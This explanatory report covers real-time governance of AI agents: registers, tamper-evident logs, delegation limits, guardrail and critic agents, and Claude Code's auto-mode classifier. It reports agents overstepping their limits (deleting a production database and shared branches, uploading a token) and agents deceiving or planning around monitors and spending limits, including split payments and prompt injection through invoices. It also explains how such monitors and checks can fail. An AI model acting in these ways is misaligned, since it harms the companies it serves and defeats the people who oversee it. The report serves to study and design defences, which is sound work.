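# Real-time AI governance: AI agents that check other agents, agentic budgeting and human accountability

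## From periodic review to continuous checks

Real-time AI governance means applying controls to AI systems while they work, instead of supervising them through meetings and reports weeks or months later. Interest in it grew as companies began to use AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps and can act through tools, such as by running code or making a payment. Other AI systems do much of the checking, while named people set the rules and answer for the results.

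An agent works in a loop. Someone gives it a goal, and a language model chooses a first step and a tool. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. A purchasing agent at a factory might check the stock records, find that a part is running low, ask suppliers for prices, place an order and pay the invoice. Earlier AI assistants only produced drafts, and an employee decided whether to send them. In *Agentic AI governance*, an undated brief, the consultancy Bain calls that decision an important control that agents remove for many tasks. Bain also notes that conventional business software is deterministic (the same input gives the same output), whereas agents are probabilistic and depend on models and outside tools that other companies can change without notice.

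### Governance by calendar

Most organisations, according to Bain, control generative AI through documents and meetings. A team usually starts by filling in an intake form that describes the system it wants to use, the data involved and the likely risks. A committee or an architecture review board then approves the project, rejects it or asks for changes. A policy document sets out what employees may do with the system, and once a year auditors compare a sample of records with the policy. The trade publication SecureWorld, in *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem*, adds annual training modules and one-off "acceptable use" memos to the list, and argues that they satisfy a compliance requirement without building anyone's judgement.

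All this can work when the system under review changes slowly and a person checks its output before it reaches the outside world. Otherwise, review can require hundreds of people. Suppose a company runs 200 agents and each takes 1,000 actions a day. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action gets through 240 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need about 833 full-time reviewers to check all 200,000.

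A small random sample will probably miss rare errors. A single agent at that pace takes 365,000 actions a year. If one in every thousand is wrong, it makes 365 errors a year, and an auditor who draws 60 records at random has about a 6 percent chance (1 − 0.999^60) of seeing any of them.

Delay also matters, because the number of bad actions an agent takes before anyone notices a fault is roughly the number per day multiplied by the days until detection. Suppose a fault affects everything an agent does, at 1,000 actions a day, and begins the morning after a quarterly review. The agent will take about 90,000 faulty actions before the next review. A daily check would cut that to 1,000, and a check before each action would cut it to zero for faults the check can recognise.

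When a committee approves ordinary software, it reviews the design, which then governs individual actions. But AI agents change after approval. Bain notes that their prompts change, their data sources evolve and they pick up new capabilities from shared libraries. A board that approved a purchasing agent in January may never have reviewed the version running in June.

### McKinsey's proposal

The best-known outline of an alternative is McKinsey's *The agentic organization*, an article published on September 26, 2025. It describes a company in which people and AI agents work side by side, and devotes one of its five parts to governance. McKinsey argues that governance "cannot remain a periodic, paper-heavy exercise" and should instead run in real time, use data and be built into the workflow.

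In what McKinsey calls agentic budgeting, agents propose budgets, run forecasts and report on spending, while finance staff test and interpret the results. Control agents within the workflow check the working agents. McKinsey names critic agents that challenge outputs, guardrail agents that enforce policy and compliance agents that monitor regulation. It borrows the idea of built-in checks from DevSecOps, in which software teams build automatic security checks into every release instead of leaving security to a final inspection. A company using this scheme can log and explain each action as it happens, and its governance framework covers each agent from creation to retirement.

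People keep final accountability in this scheme but no longer review work line by line. They write policies, look at outliers and decide how closely to involve themselves. McKinsey acknowledges that too much human involvement would pull the agents "back to human speed" and that human attention limits how many agents a company can use. That limit applies even if, as McKinsey claims from its own experience, two to five people can supervise 50 to 100 agents.

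McKinsey, a consultancy, bases this proposal on what it calls "early signals" from client work and on insights from technology leaders and investors. The passage on governance names no company, describes no sample, and does not measure how often a critic agent finds a real fault or a guardrail agent stops a bad action. Most of it is in the future tense, and its only report of current practice is that early movers are "experimenting" with agentic budgeting. The article does give a few results from elsewhere in McKinsey's clients' businesses, such as reductions of up to 50 percent in the time and effort one unnamed bank spent on modernising old systems, but these concern productivity. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganisations of this kind. The design may still be sound, but the evidence for it has to come from other sources.

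Bain makes the same complaint about documents and meetings but proposes a slightly different remedy. It wants the rules built into the platform on which the agents run, "written as code rather than policy", with hard caps on spending and running time. A coded cap applies to every agent every time. A control agent that relies on a language model uses something closer to judgement, so it can handle cases no programmer foresaw but can also get them wrong. Many systems combine the two, and a good deal depends on which one makes the final decision.

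### Continuous auditing at AT&T

The idea of replacing yearly audits with continuous ones is several decades old. In 1991, Miklos Vasarhelyi and F. B. Halper described a "continuous process audit system" for AT&T's financial computers. *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) explains how the system operated.

AT&T's large systems already produced daily reports for managers, and the audit system sent electronic copies to a separate workstation, where software extracted selected figures into a database. For a billing system, these might include the number of bills due, the number held back because of serious errors and the total dollars billed. The software raised an alarm when a figure exceeded its standard. It also tested whether figures agreed with one another. For example, dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed their checks, adjusted for any change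 in the invoices the system was holding over.

Vasarhelyi recommended four levels of alarm. The lowest concerned faults in the audit system itself. The second alerted operating managers, the third called in an auditor, and the fourth warned top management of a serious crisis. Tests that auditors normally performed once a year ran every day, and the auditor could wait for exceptions.

The paper acknowledges the system's weak points, most of which also apply to AI agents. The rules that the team built into the system had received "very little validation". Vasarhelyi thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set sensible alarm thresholds. When a computer took over a clerk's work, the organisation also lost the clerk's supervisor, who could sense when something looked odd. He also distinguished measuring a process from monitoring it in real time, which includes the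 power to interrupt it. The AT&T system only measured, so it could show an auditor that yesterday's bills were wrong but could not stop them from going out.

The method spread anyway. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half of the responding firms used some form of continuous auditing and most of the others planned to. One reason was the volume of transactions. According to *Design and Implementation of Continuous Monitoring and Auditing*, a paper on SAP's business software, a large organisation handles hundreds of thousands of them, and the suspicious ones need detailed investigation.

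### The market access rule

Stock trading is a closer parallel because its controls were meant to interrupt trading. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through them. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to the exchange without any screening.

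The SEC similarly multiplied speed by delay when it explained the rule in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). A trading algorithm could place 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned and kept repeating an order for 300 shares at $20, and the broker took two minutes to notice, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that controls acting only after the trade were inadequate.

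The rule therefore combines automatic checks, which take a fraction of a second per order, with human accountability for those checks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the broker's controls must reject any order that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, or that looks erroneous because of its price, its size or its duplication of another order. Surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after each trade. The broker must review the whole arrangement at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The SEC's cost estimate allowed five hours of the chief executive's time a year for this.

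Some commenters on the draft wanted the exchanges to run the checks, since an exchange could treat all orders alike. The SEC let brokers use exchange tools as part of their arrangements but kept the brokers responsible. It also required brokers to have direct and exclusive control of the checks, with limited exceptions, partly because some had been relying on their customers' assurances. Companies that buy agents and safety checks from the same supplier face a similar choice.

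The market access rule had its first big test in its second year, at Knight Capital, a New Jersey brokerage. On August 1, 2012, a known coding defect in the firm's order router caused it to send more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, as republished by UNSW. That is about 1,500 orders a second. The Los Angeles Times, in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), put the losses at more than $460 million.

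Knight had set limits, but the law firm Seward & Kissel reports that Knight never linked its trading accounts to them, so orders kept flowing after it had passed its own thresholds. A legal alert on Mondaq adds that Knight relied on people to watch its exposure and had no automated alerts. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, and the SEC did not accept this as a statement that it complied. The SEC also found that Knight's review of its controls mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, with too little attention to what a malfunctioning router might do.

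The SEC has since brought a case against a chief executive personally over the certification. It described the case as its first of that kind, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules*. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, still lists firms without reasonable pre-trade limits among its findings in *Market Access Rule*.

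Both precedents support checking early and holding a named person accountable. They offer much less support for using AI to check AI, because AT&T's software and the brokers' filters only compared numbers with thresholds, which did not require interpreting what was being checked.

### What each supervisory agent does

A supervisory agent is any AI system whose job is to check other agents. McKinsey's three labels become useful once each specifies when an agent acts and what it has the power to do.

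Before a working agent carries out a proposed action, a guardrail agent allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. A critic agent looks for faults in work such as plans, reports or code and sends it back for revision, but it has no control over payments unless the company gives it that power. A compliance agent compares conduct over time with laws and internal rules and reports breaches, usually after the actions have taken place.

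An example in Vasarhelyi's paper shows why companies need the compliance role, even though it comes last. A manager with authority to spend up to $1,000 repeatedly splits larger purchases into pieces below that amount. Each piece passes a check on single purchases, and the pattern appears only across many purchases.

Companies that sell such systems use the words much more loosely. In *McKinsey says agentic enterprises need automated guardrails*, the software firm meshIQ reserves "guardrail" for a control that acts before execution, with four possible outcomes: allow, confirm, escalate or deny. McKinsey calls all its control agents, including critics, "embedded guardrails".

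The research firm Gartner (2025) prefers the term "guardian agents" for both assistants that help users review content and autonomous agents that redirect or block actions. It divides them into reviewers, which examine AI output; monitors, which track actions for later follow-up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions during operation. These correspond roughly to critic, compliance and guardrail agents, although Gartner's definition of a monitor doesn't require legal knowledge. Gartner predicts that guardian agents will make up at least 10 to 15 percent of the market for agentic AI by 2030. It published no method for the forecast, which it released with a poll of 147 technology executives at a Gartner webinar, only 28 percent of whom had deployed any agents. The poll may overstate adoption, because people who attend a webinar on AI agents are probably more interested in them than most.

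Gartner followed up with a market guide in early 2026. Cato Networks, a networking and security company listed in the guide, summarises the capabilities covered as visibility and traceability, continuous assurance and evaluation, and inspection and enforcement at run time. Another listed vendor, Holistic AI, quotes the guide's definition of guardian agents as a "blend of AI governance and AI runtime controls". Under that definition, a product could be called a guardian agent without being able to stop anything. A buyer learns more from asking when the product acts and whether it can halt an action than from the label.

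### Two kinds of error

A check can fail by letting a harmful action through or by stopping a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the check lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags. Statisticians call them the false-negative and false-positive rates. Suppose a guardrail agent examines 10,000 proposed actions, 100 of them harmful:

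| Proposed actions | Let through | Blocked or flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 10 | 90 | Miss rate: 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| 9,900 harmless | 9,702 | 198 | False-alarm rate: 198 ÷ 9,900 = 2% |

The two rates have different denominators. With a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, 198 of the 288 flagged actions that a person reviews, or 69 percent, are harmless. Harmless actions are so much more common that even a small share of them outnumbers the harmful ones.

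A check's miss rate and false-alarm rate each mean little alone, because a check can avoid all misses by blocking everything or all false alarms by allowing everything. Making a check stricter usually lowers its miss rate and raises its false-alarm rate.

At the company with 200,000 actions a day, the same check and the same mix of actions would produce 5,760 flags. At two minutes each, 24 reviewers could handle them, instead of 833. The check would also let through 200 harmful actions a day without a person seeing them first. That may be tolerable if the actions are misfiled documents, but not if they are payments to fraudsters.

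### A payment over the limit

A spending limit is an enforced ceiling on the money, computing or number of actions an agent may use. Suppose the factory's purchasing agent has a limit of $25,000 per payment and proposes to pay a supplier $48,000.

The company's register of agents shows which agent this is, who owns it and what it may do. An entry for the request goes into the action log, the stored record of what the agent was asked, what it did and on whose authority. A guardrail agent compares the payment with the limit before any money moves. A critic agent examines the agent's grounds for the purchase, including the invoice. The budget shows whether the department has the money. Escalation, the passing of a decision from an agent to a person, sends the case to someone with authority over larger sums. A compliance agent later compares the payment with the agent's other dealings with the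 same supplier. The accountable person is a named human who must explain the agent's conduct, can change or stop the agent, and bears the consequences if the $48,000 should not have been paid.

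## Agent registers and action logs

Every later check on the $48,000 payment depends on the agent register and the action log. A guardrail agent that looks up an out-of-date limit will allow the wrong payments, even if its model is very capable.

### What the register holds

A register entry gives an agent a unique identifier and records its purpose, owner, permissions, model version and the date when somebody must renew or retire it. The model version matters because an upgrade can change how an agent behaves even if its instructions stay the same. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum describes an agent that makes a decision it should have left alone because its new model's confidence just reaches a threshold that the old model's did not. Baum, whose company Roval sells AI governance software, would also record the risk of an agent's task and, separately, the agent's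 "blast radius", the harm it could do with everything it can access. An agent that summarises meetings has a low-risk task but a large blast radius if it can also open the payroll files.

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a company that skipped this step. A team in a hurry lets a procurement agent use an existing service account (a login meant for software) that has broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that breach spending authority, and the agent has changed suppliers' bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, and investigators have to piece events together from chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs.

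Broad permissions have also caused losses. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the production database and its backups. The chief executive said this happened because the agent could run deletion commands without asking anyone. A register entry that lists such a permission gives the owner a chance to remove it, although the register itself would not have stopped the deletion.

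### Why agents are hard to find

Companies already keep inventories of servers, applications and users, but Baum argues that agents don't appear in any of them. An agent has no network address of its own and may run as a scheduled function inside another company's software. One subscription application may contain ten AI features, each with its own access to data. The identity system lists an employee's account, but it doesn't show that an agent is using the account 200 times an hour.

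Some agents are forgotten side projects that kept running after their developers changed jobs. Others come with purchased software and are switched on by default. Baum says that when a board asks how many agents the company has, the usual answer is "I don't know", but he cites no survey and sells an inventory product.

Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may exist for minutes, create a second agent for part of its task and shut it down after one tool call. A company that reviews access every quarter will miss such agents, so the software that creates an agent has to register it at the same time. The company can also make the register harder to bypass by issuing credentials only to registered agents, though an unregistered agent can still use an employee's login.

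### Separate names for people and agents

Borrowed logins are common because they are the quickest way to give an agent access, but they put the employee's name on everything the agent does. A submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), hosted by the OpenID Foundation (2026), a digital identity standards body, reports that private equity firms have AI assistants reading merger documents under partners' logins, and that insurers have agents deciding claims under human adjusters' logins. It doesn't name any firms. If such an agent does something nobody authorised, investigators can't tell from the logs whether the agent or the person did it.

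NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, turns this into a rule in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the whole business, such as sorting support tickets, acts under its own name. When an agent does a task for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, the agent may do only what it and the person are both permitted to do, and the logs show both names.

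### When one agent instructs another

Thakker's rule extends to longer chains. Suppose a production planner with a $30,000 limit per purchase asks the factory's purchasing agent, which has a $25,000 limit, to restock a bearing. The purchasing agent passes the invoice to a payment agent that serves the whole company and may pay up to $100,000.

The authority left at the end of the chain should be whatever every link has in common. In set notation, where A stands for the actions each party may take:

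A(final) = A(planner) ∩ A(purchasing agent) ∩ A(payment agent)

For spending limits, this is the smallest of the three, $25,000, so the $48,000 payment has to go to a person for approval. But if the payment agent checks only its own limit, it sends the money. The purchasing agent has then used a more powerful agent to do something it could not do itself. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

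Handovers can also lose information. The planner may specify approved suppliers only, but the purchasing agent drops that condition when it shortens the task to "pay this invoice". The finance system may record the payment agent as the requester without naming the planner anywhere. A lost approval can also block a legitimate payment, as when a director approves the larger sum but the payment agent never receives the approval.

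To make the action traceable, each handover needs its own record of who passed the task to whom, what the task was, which limits and conditions applied, when the permission expires and which earlier handover it came from. An investigator can then follow the links back from the payment to the planner. The permission usually travels as a token, a signed digital pass that the receiving system can verify. NIST points to the Transaction Tokens specification, still in development, which is meant to carry the original context along the chain and narrow the authority at each step. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, which draws on a blog post by the software vendor WorkOS, describes delegation over several steps as the unresolved hard problem.

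An unbroken chain of valid tokens may not prove that a person approved a particular payment. Dominic Forrest of iProov, quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, says that a passkey or password alone can't show whether a human or an agent used it. iProov proposes a live face check, which it sells. A cheaper precaution is to keep the approval step in a system that the agent has no credentials for.

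### A log entry for the payment

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can export records of users' prompts, decisions to approve or refuse a tool, the results of each tool, and network connections that its rules allowed or denied, as OpenAI (2026) explains. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, want an industry-wide format that covers the model, the tools and the data an agent used. With the delegation details added, an entry for the invented purchasing example might look like this:

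| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48213; March 3, 10:42:07 |
| Original request | Restock bearing B-20, approved suppliers only |
| On whose behalf | Production planner, limit $30,000 |
| Chain | Planner to purchasing agent PA-07 to payment agent PY-02, with links to both handovers |
| Versions | Model and instructions of each agent at that time |
| Data used | Stock record, three quotations, invoice 5519 |
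| Proposed action | Pay the supplier $48,000 |
| Stated reason | Stock will run out in nine days |
| Authority | $25,000, the smallest limit in the chain |
| Check and decision | Payment limit exceeded; escalate |
| Human decision | Pending with the purchasing director |
| Result | No money sent |

The director's decision should become a new entry linked to this one, because a log that people can edit is weak evidence. The log also has to include actions that never ran. Without them nobody can calculate a check's false-alarm rate or notice an agent that keeps testing a limit.

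### Actions, reasons and network traffic

Most of this entry records actions. Such records can show that the agent proposed a payment and that a rule stopped it, but they show little about why the agent proposed it. OpenAI notes that ordinary security logs have the same gap, since they record that a program started or a file changed, and staff have to guess what the user wanted. Storing the original request with the action often makes the reason clear.

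The agent's stated reasoning can reveal even more. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents coordinated their actions faster than people could track. Inc. Russia reports that the agents left signs of deception in their own notes, including plans to manipulate evidence. Zac Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, considers such reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble and compares it to malware that announces itself. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence, because a model may omit its real reasons. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, advises treating an agent's own account as a claim that investigators still have to check.

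Network records show which systems an agent contacted, when, and how much data was transferred. A separate gateway can produce them without relying on the agent, so they are good evidence that data left the company. But they are of little use for detecting misuse inside a permitted system, because looking up a supplier's bank details and changing them may both appear as short connections to the same finance server.

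### Cost, privacy and tampering

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that if a bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool use, the cost of keeping and processing the data would be impractical. They give no figure, but storage may cost less than processing, which includes searching the logs. At the company with 200,000 actions a day, entries of 50 kilobytes each would come to 10 gigabytes a day, or 3.65 terabytes a year, which fits on one hard disk. If each entry also kept everything the model read, and so took up perhaps a megabyte, the total would be 73 terabytes a year.

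One proposal is to log actions in more detail where the stakes are higher and to sample the rest, as network engineers do when they record one packet in every 1,000. Sampling can reveal patterns in traffic, but it doesn't provide accountability, because a one-in-1,000 sample has only a 0.1 percent chance of including a particular $48,000 payment. Companies would do better to keep a record of every payment, deletion and permission change, and to sample only actions that nobody will need to trace.

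Another company may also hold much of the evidence about what an agent did. Parnes, an executive at a security vendor, says that the agent's supplier holds its trace while the customer holds the logs of the systems the agent used. Baum says that some software suppliers charge extra to show what their built-in agents do. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents wanted contracts to spell out suppliers' duties, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If a customer asks for the trace only after an incident, the supplier may already have deleted it.

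Collecting these records conflicts with privacy because prompts and invoices contain personal details. NIST also warns that logs often contain unprotected passwords and access keys. Srikumar and Nguyen want the log format to specify what companies record, who may read it and how long they keep it. Short retention protects employees and customers, but Parnes argues for longer retention because companies often discover incidents late. One compromise is to keep the basic record of actions for years and delete the full prompts much sooner.

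Finally, an agent with access to its own log could alter it. The basic protection is to have separate software write the log somewhere the agent has no credentials to access. Cryptography can then expose changes by anyone else. The software computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the entry changes. It combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Anyone with an earlier copy of that fingerprint can detect a later edit. About 18 hashes are enough to prove that one entry belongs to a log of 200,000.

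A proposal on the website of the IETF, which publishes internet standards, applies this method to agent records. Its reference version signs a new overall fingerprint every five minutes. According to the proposal, no one can prevent a log's operator from refusing to record an event. A signed receipt issued when the event arrives can only expose the omission afterwards. The hashes also don't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it.

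### AI monitoring or network logs

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and one of three auditors of the July incident, told Inc. Russia that there was too much data to work out what had happened without AI. The software writer Simon Willison is wary of using one model to watch another, because the watched model may suspect it is being monitored and try to deceive its monitor. He says models have already done something like this. He prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis, and thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic monitored its networks carefully enough. Avery Pennarun, head of the networking company Tailscale, thinks the problem is not fundamentally new and would apply the access controls that companies already use for people.

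Some government users favour a similar approach. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, relies on minimal permissions and continuous network monitoring, partly because his department can't afford a person at every step. However, the NIST workshop found that conventional monitoring may miss unauthorised agent actions and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack an agent. Its participants also wanted records of the agent's reasoning.

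Greenblatt mainly discusses reading the records and Willison discusses collecting them, so a company can follow both. Access controls deserve priority because they limit harm even when nobody notices an attack. NIST warns, however, that an agent may still gain more access by finding abandoned credentials or exploiting a flaw. Logs kept outside the agent's reach come next, and AI can then sort through them. OpenAI works roughly this way. Network rules restrict where Codex can connect, and when a security alert arrives, an AI system reads the Codex logs and reports to human staff. OpenAI doesn't say how often that system is right, and none of these advocates gives a miss rate for their preferred method.

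### Standards still in draft

The main US programme is NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, launched in February 2026. It supports voluntary guidelines for industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on how agents prove their identity. It does not require companies to keep a register or a log.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is doing the more detailed work. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public basic questions, including what information an agent's identity needs, whether that identity should last beyond one task, and how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation in a tamper-resistant log. It proposed building on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets one service act on a user's behalf without the user's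 password, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity. The paper received more than 600 responses.

The centre followed up on October 27 with ten principles, in Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. They treat each agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with temporary and revocable access and a record it cannot alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST concedes that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. The practical guide, with tested examples, is still to come, and in mid-November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies must now use for AI.)

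Guidance on identity and access is further along than guidance on logging. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published version 1.0 of *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March, and in September NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting access tokens. For logging, NIST plans to study what should change for AI and may then update its general guide to managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The IETF proposal for agent records is still a draft, so for now a company that wants comparable logs from several suppliers has to specify the fields itself.

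## Guardrail agents: checking an action before it runs

A guardrail agent can reliably stop the $48,000 payment only if the purchasing agent has no other route to the finance system. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls this "enforced" compliance. Under "voluntary" compliance, the purchasing agent has instructions to ask first but can still pay without asking, perhaps because of hidden instructions in a fraudulent invoice.

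### From request to verdict

The request lists the agent, the person it acts for, the supplier, the bank account, the invoice and the amount. Ordinary software first checks these details against fixed rules, which takes a fraction of a second. A rule might block any payment to a supplier missing from the approved list, or allow repeat orders under $500 when the invoice matches the order. Payments above the agent's spending limit go to a person, so the purchasing director receives the $48,000 request without a model reviewing it.

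Now suppose the invoice is for $18,000 and comes from an approved supplier. No rule blocks it, but it includes $6,000 for "installation advice", and the production planner asked only for bearings. Deciding whether the request covers that charge requires interpretation, so the guardrail agent uses a language model to judge whether the planner authorised the payment, based on the request, the proposed payment and the company's written policy. If the planner did, the payment goes through. If not, the guardrail agent blocks it and returns a reason, so the purchasing agent can ask the supplier for a corrected invoice. If the answer depends on something only the planner knows, the guardrail agent escalates.

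Checking the fixed rules first keeps the model's mistakes from overriding them. A forged note on an invoice might persuade a model that the director had already approved $48,000, but the model never decides that case. The verdict should cover only the exact payment the guardrail agent examined. If the purchasing agent changes the bank account afterwards, the payment needs a new check.

### When no verdict arrives

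Sometimes the model takes too long, its supplier has an outage, or the software waiting for its answer can't parse it. The company then has to choose between failing closed, where the action doesn't run, and failing open, where it runs unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues argue that failing closed is the only acceptable default where regulation requires the controls. Failing open would also give an attacker a reason to overload the check.

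The disadvantage is that a broken check can stop every agent in the company. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend backup systems and constant monitoring of the check. A few actions, such as shutting down an overheating machine, may also be more dangerous to block than to allow. These actions need a fixed rule that works without the model.

Two widely used coding agents block an action when they can't complete the check on it. OpenAI's Codex denies a request if its reviewer times out, hits a software error or returns a malformed answer, according to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), a blog post about the product. Anthropic's Claude Code denies an action if its server returns no verdict, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

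The log should record timeouts and refusals separately. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for Codex's reviewer, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe. An agent that mistook a timeout for a refusal might abandon a good plan, and counting timeouts as refusals would overstate the check's false-alarm rate.

### Why the earlier steps matter

After the guardrail agent stops the $48,000 payment, the purchasing agent might try two payments of $24,000 against the same invoice, much as the manager in Vasarhelyi's example split purchases to stay under a limit. A guardrail that checks each payment separately would allow both.

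Kaptein and colleagues designed their framework for problems like this. They define a policy as a function that takes four inputs and returns the probability that the proposed action breaks the policy:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

| Input | Meaning | In the split payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity and register entry | Purchasing agent PA-07, limit $25,000 |
| P | The steps it has completed so far in this task | Paid $24,000 against invoice 5519 |
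| s\* | The action it proposes | Pay another $24,000 against invoice 5519 |
| Σ | The state of the organisation, shared across all agents | What other agents have paid against invoice 5519 |

A policy that adds the proposed payment to the earlier one gets $48,000 and returns 1, meaning a certain violation. Ordinary access control, which uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, returns 0 because this agent may pay invoices. If a different agent had made the first payment, the split would be visible only in the shared state, not in PA-07's own steps.

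The order of steps matters too. Reading a supplier's email, changing the supplier's bank details and paying an invoice are each routine, but in that order they are a common pattern in invoice fraud. A policy could require a person to confirm the new details before the payment. That approval becomes another step in P, so the policy can check for it.

Several policies usually apply to the same action, and the framework combines their results into one score:

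v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If three policies return 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.32. The system allows the action if the score is low, and blocks it and ends the task if the score is high. For scores in between, the system can pause for a person's approval or give the agent a hint about how to comply. The company sets the thresholds.

The formula gives the true probability of at least one violation only if the policies' violations are independent. Two policies that respond to the same suspicious fact will count it twice. Small scores also add up, so ten policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.40, which may block an action that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and advise companies to have a new policy only record its verdicts for a while.

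The calculations need not slow the agent much, because the system can keep a few running values, such as the total paid on each invoice and whether a person has approved, instead of rereading every step. Kaptein and colleagues say that most useful policies are simple yes-or-no rules about such values.

They also require a policy to be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same four inputs gets the same score. A language model can't guarantee that, so they treat its verdict as one more step in P. A fixed policy can then require a favourable verdict before the payment runs.

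The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind. Kyvvu's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has tested whether actions that score 0.7 turn out to be violations 70 percent of the time. Testing this would require many agent runs in which people had marked the real violations. Kyvvu's record of the shared state also takes time to update, so two agents that each paid half of an invoice at the same moment might both pass the check. The framework also assumes that agents don't plan around the checks, an assumption Kaptein and colleagues consider reasonable for current agents but fragile.

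### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code writes and runs software on a user's computer. For most of its history, it asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Some users turned the requests off. Auto mode, which Anthropic describes as a middle ground, gives the decision to a second AI model called a classifier.

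Anthropic built it mainly to stop agents that go too far while trying to help. In one incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

In the March version, a proposed action went through up to three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, ran immediately. So did actions covered by the user's own narrow rules.
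2. Edits to files inside the project folder also ran without a check, because developers can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else went to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of other agents.

Auto mode suspends a user's broadest permission rules, such as one allowing any Python program to run, because those rules would let the most damaging commands run without the classifier checking them.

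The classifier works in two stages. First it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block the action when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the company pays for detailed reasoning only on the rest.

Much of that reasoning is about whether the user has consented to the action. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and it prepares to delete several from the shared repository. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, the deletion is permanent and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

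### What Anthropic hides from the classifier

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so the agent can't cause a bad decision by claiming, for instance, that the user had already approved the action. It also removes the results of the agent's tools, such as the text of web pages and files, because attackers can plant instructions there.

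The classifier often doesn't need this material. If a web page leads the agent to try to send passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can block it without reading the page, because the user never requested the transfer. But it can't check whether the agent found a job number in a real record or made it up. Similarly, a version for purchasing couldn't be misled by a forged approval on an invoice, but it also couldn't compare the payment with the invoice total, so ordinary software would have to do that.

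When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's messages and tool results, it got worse at catching overeager actions. It had the fewest misses when it saw only the actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that don't come from the agent. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and gives the classifier the result.

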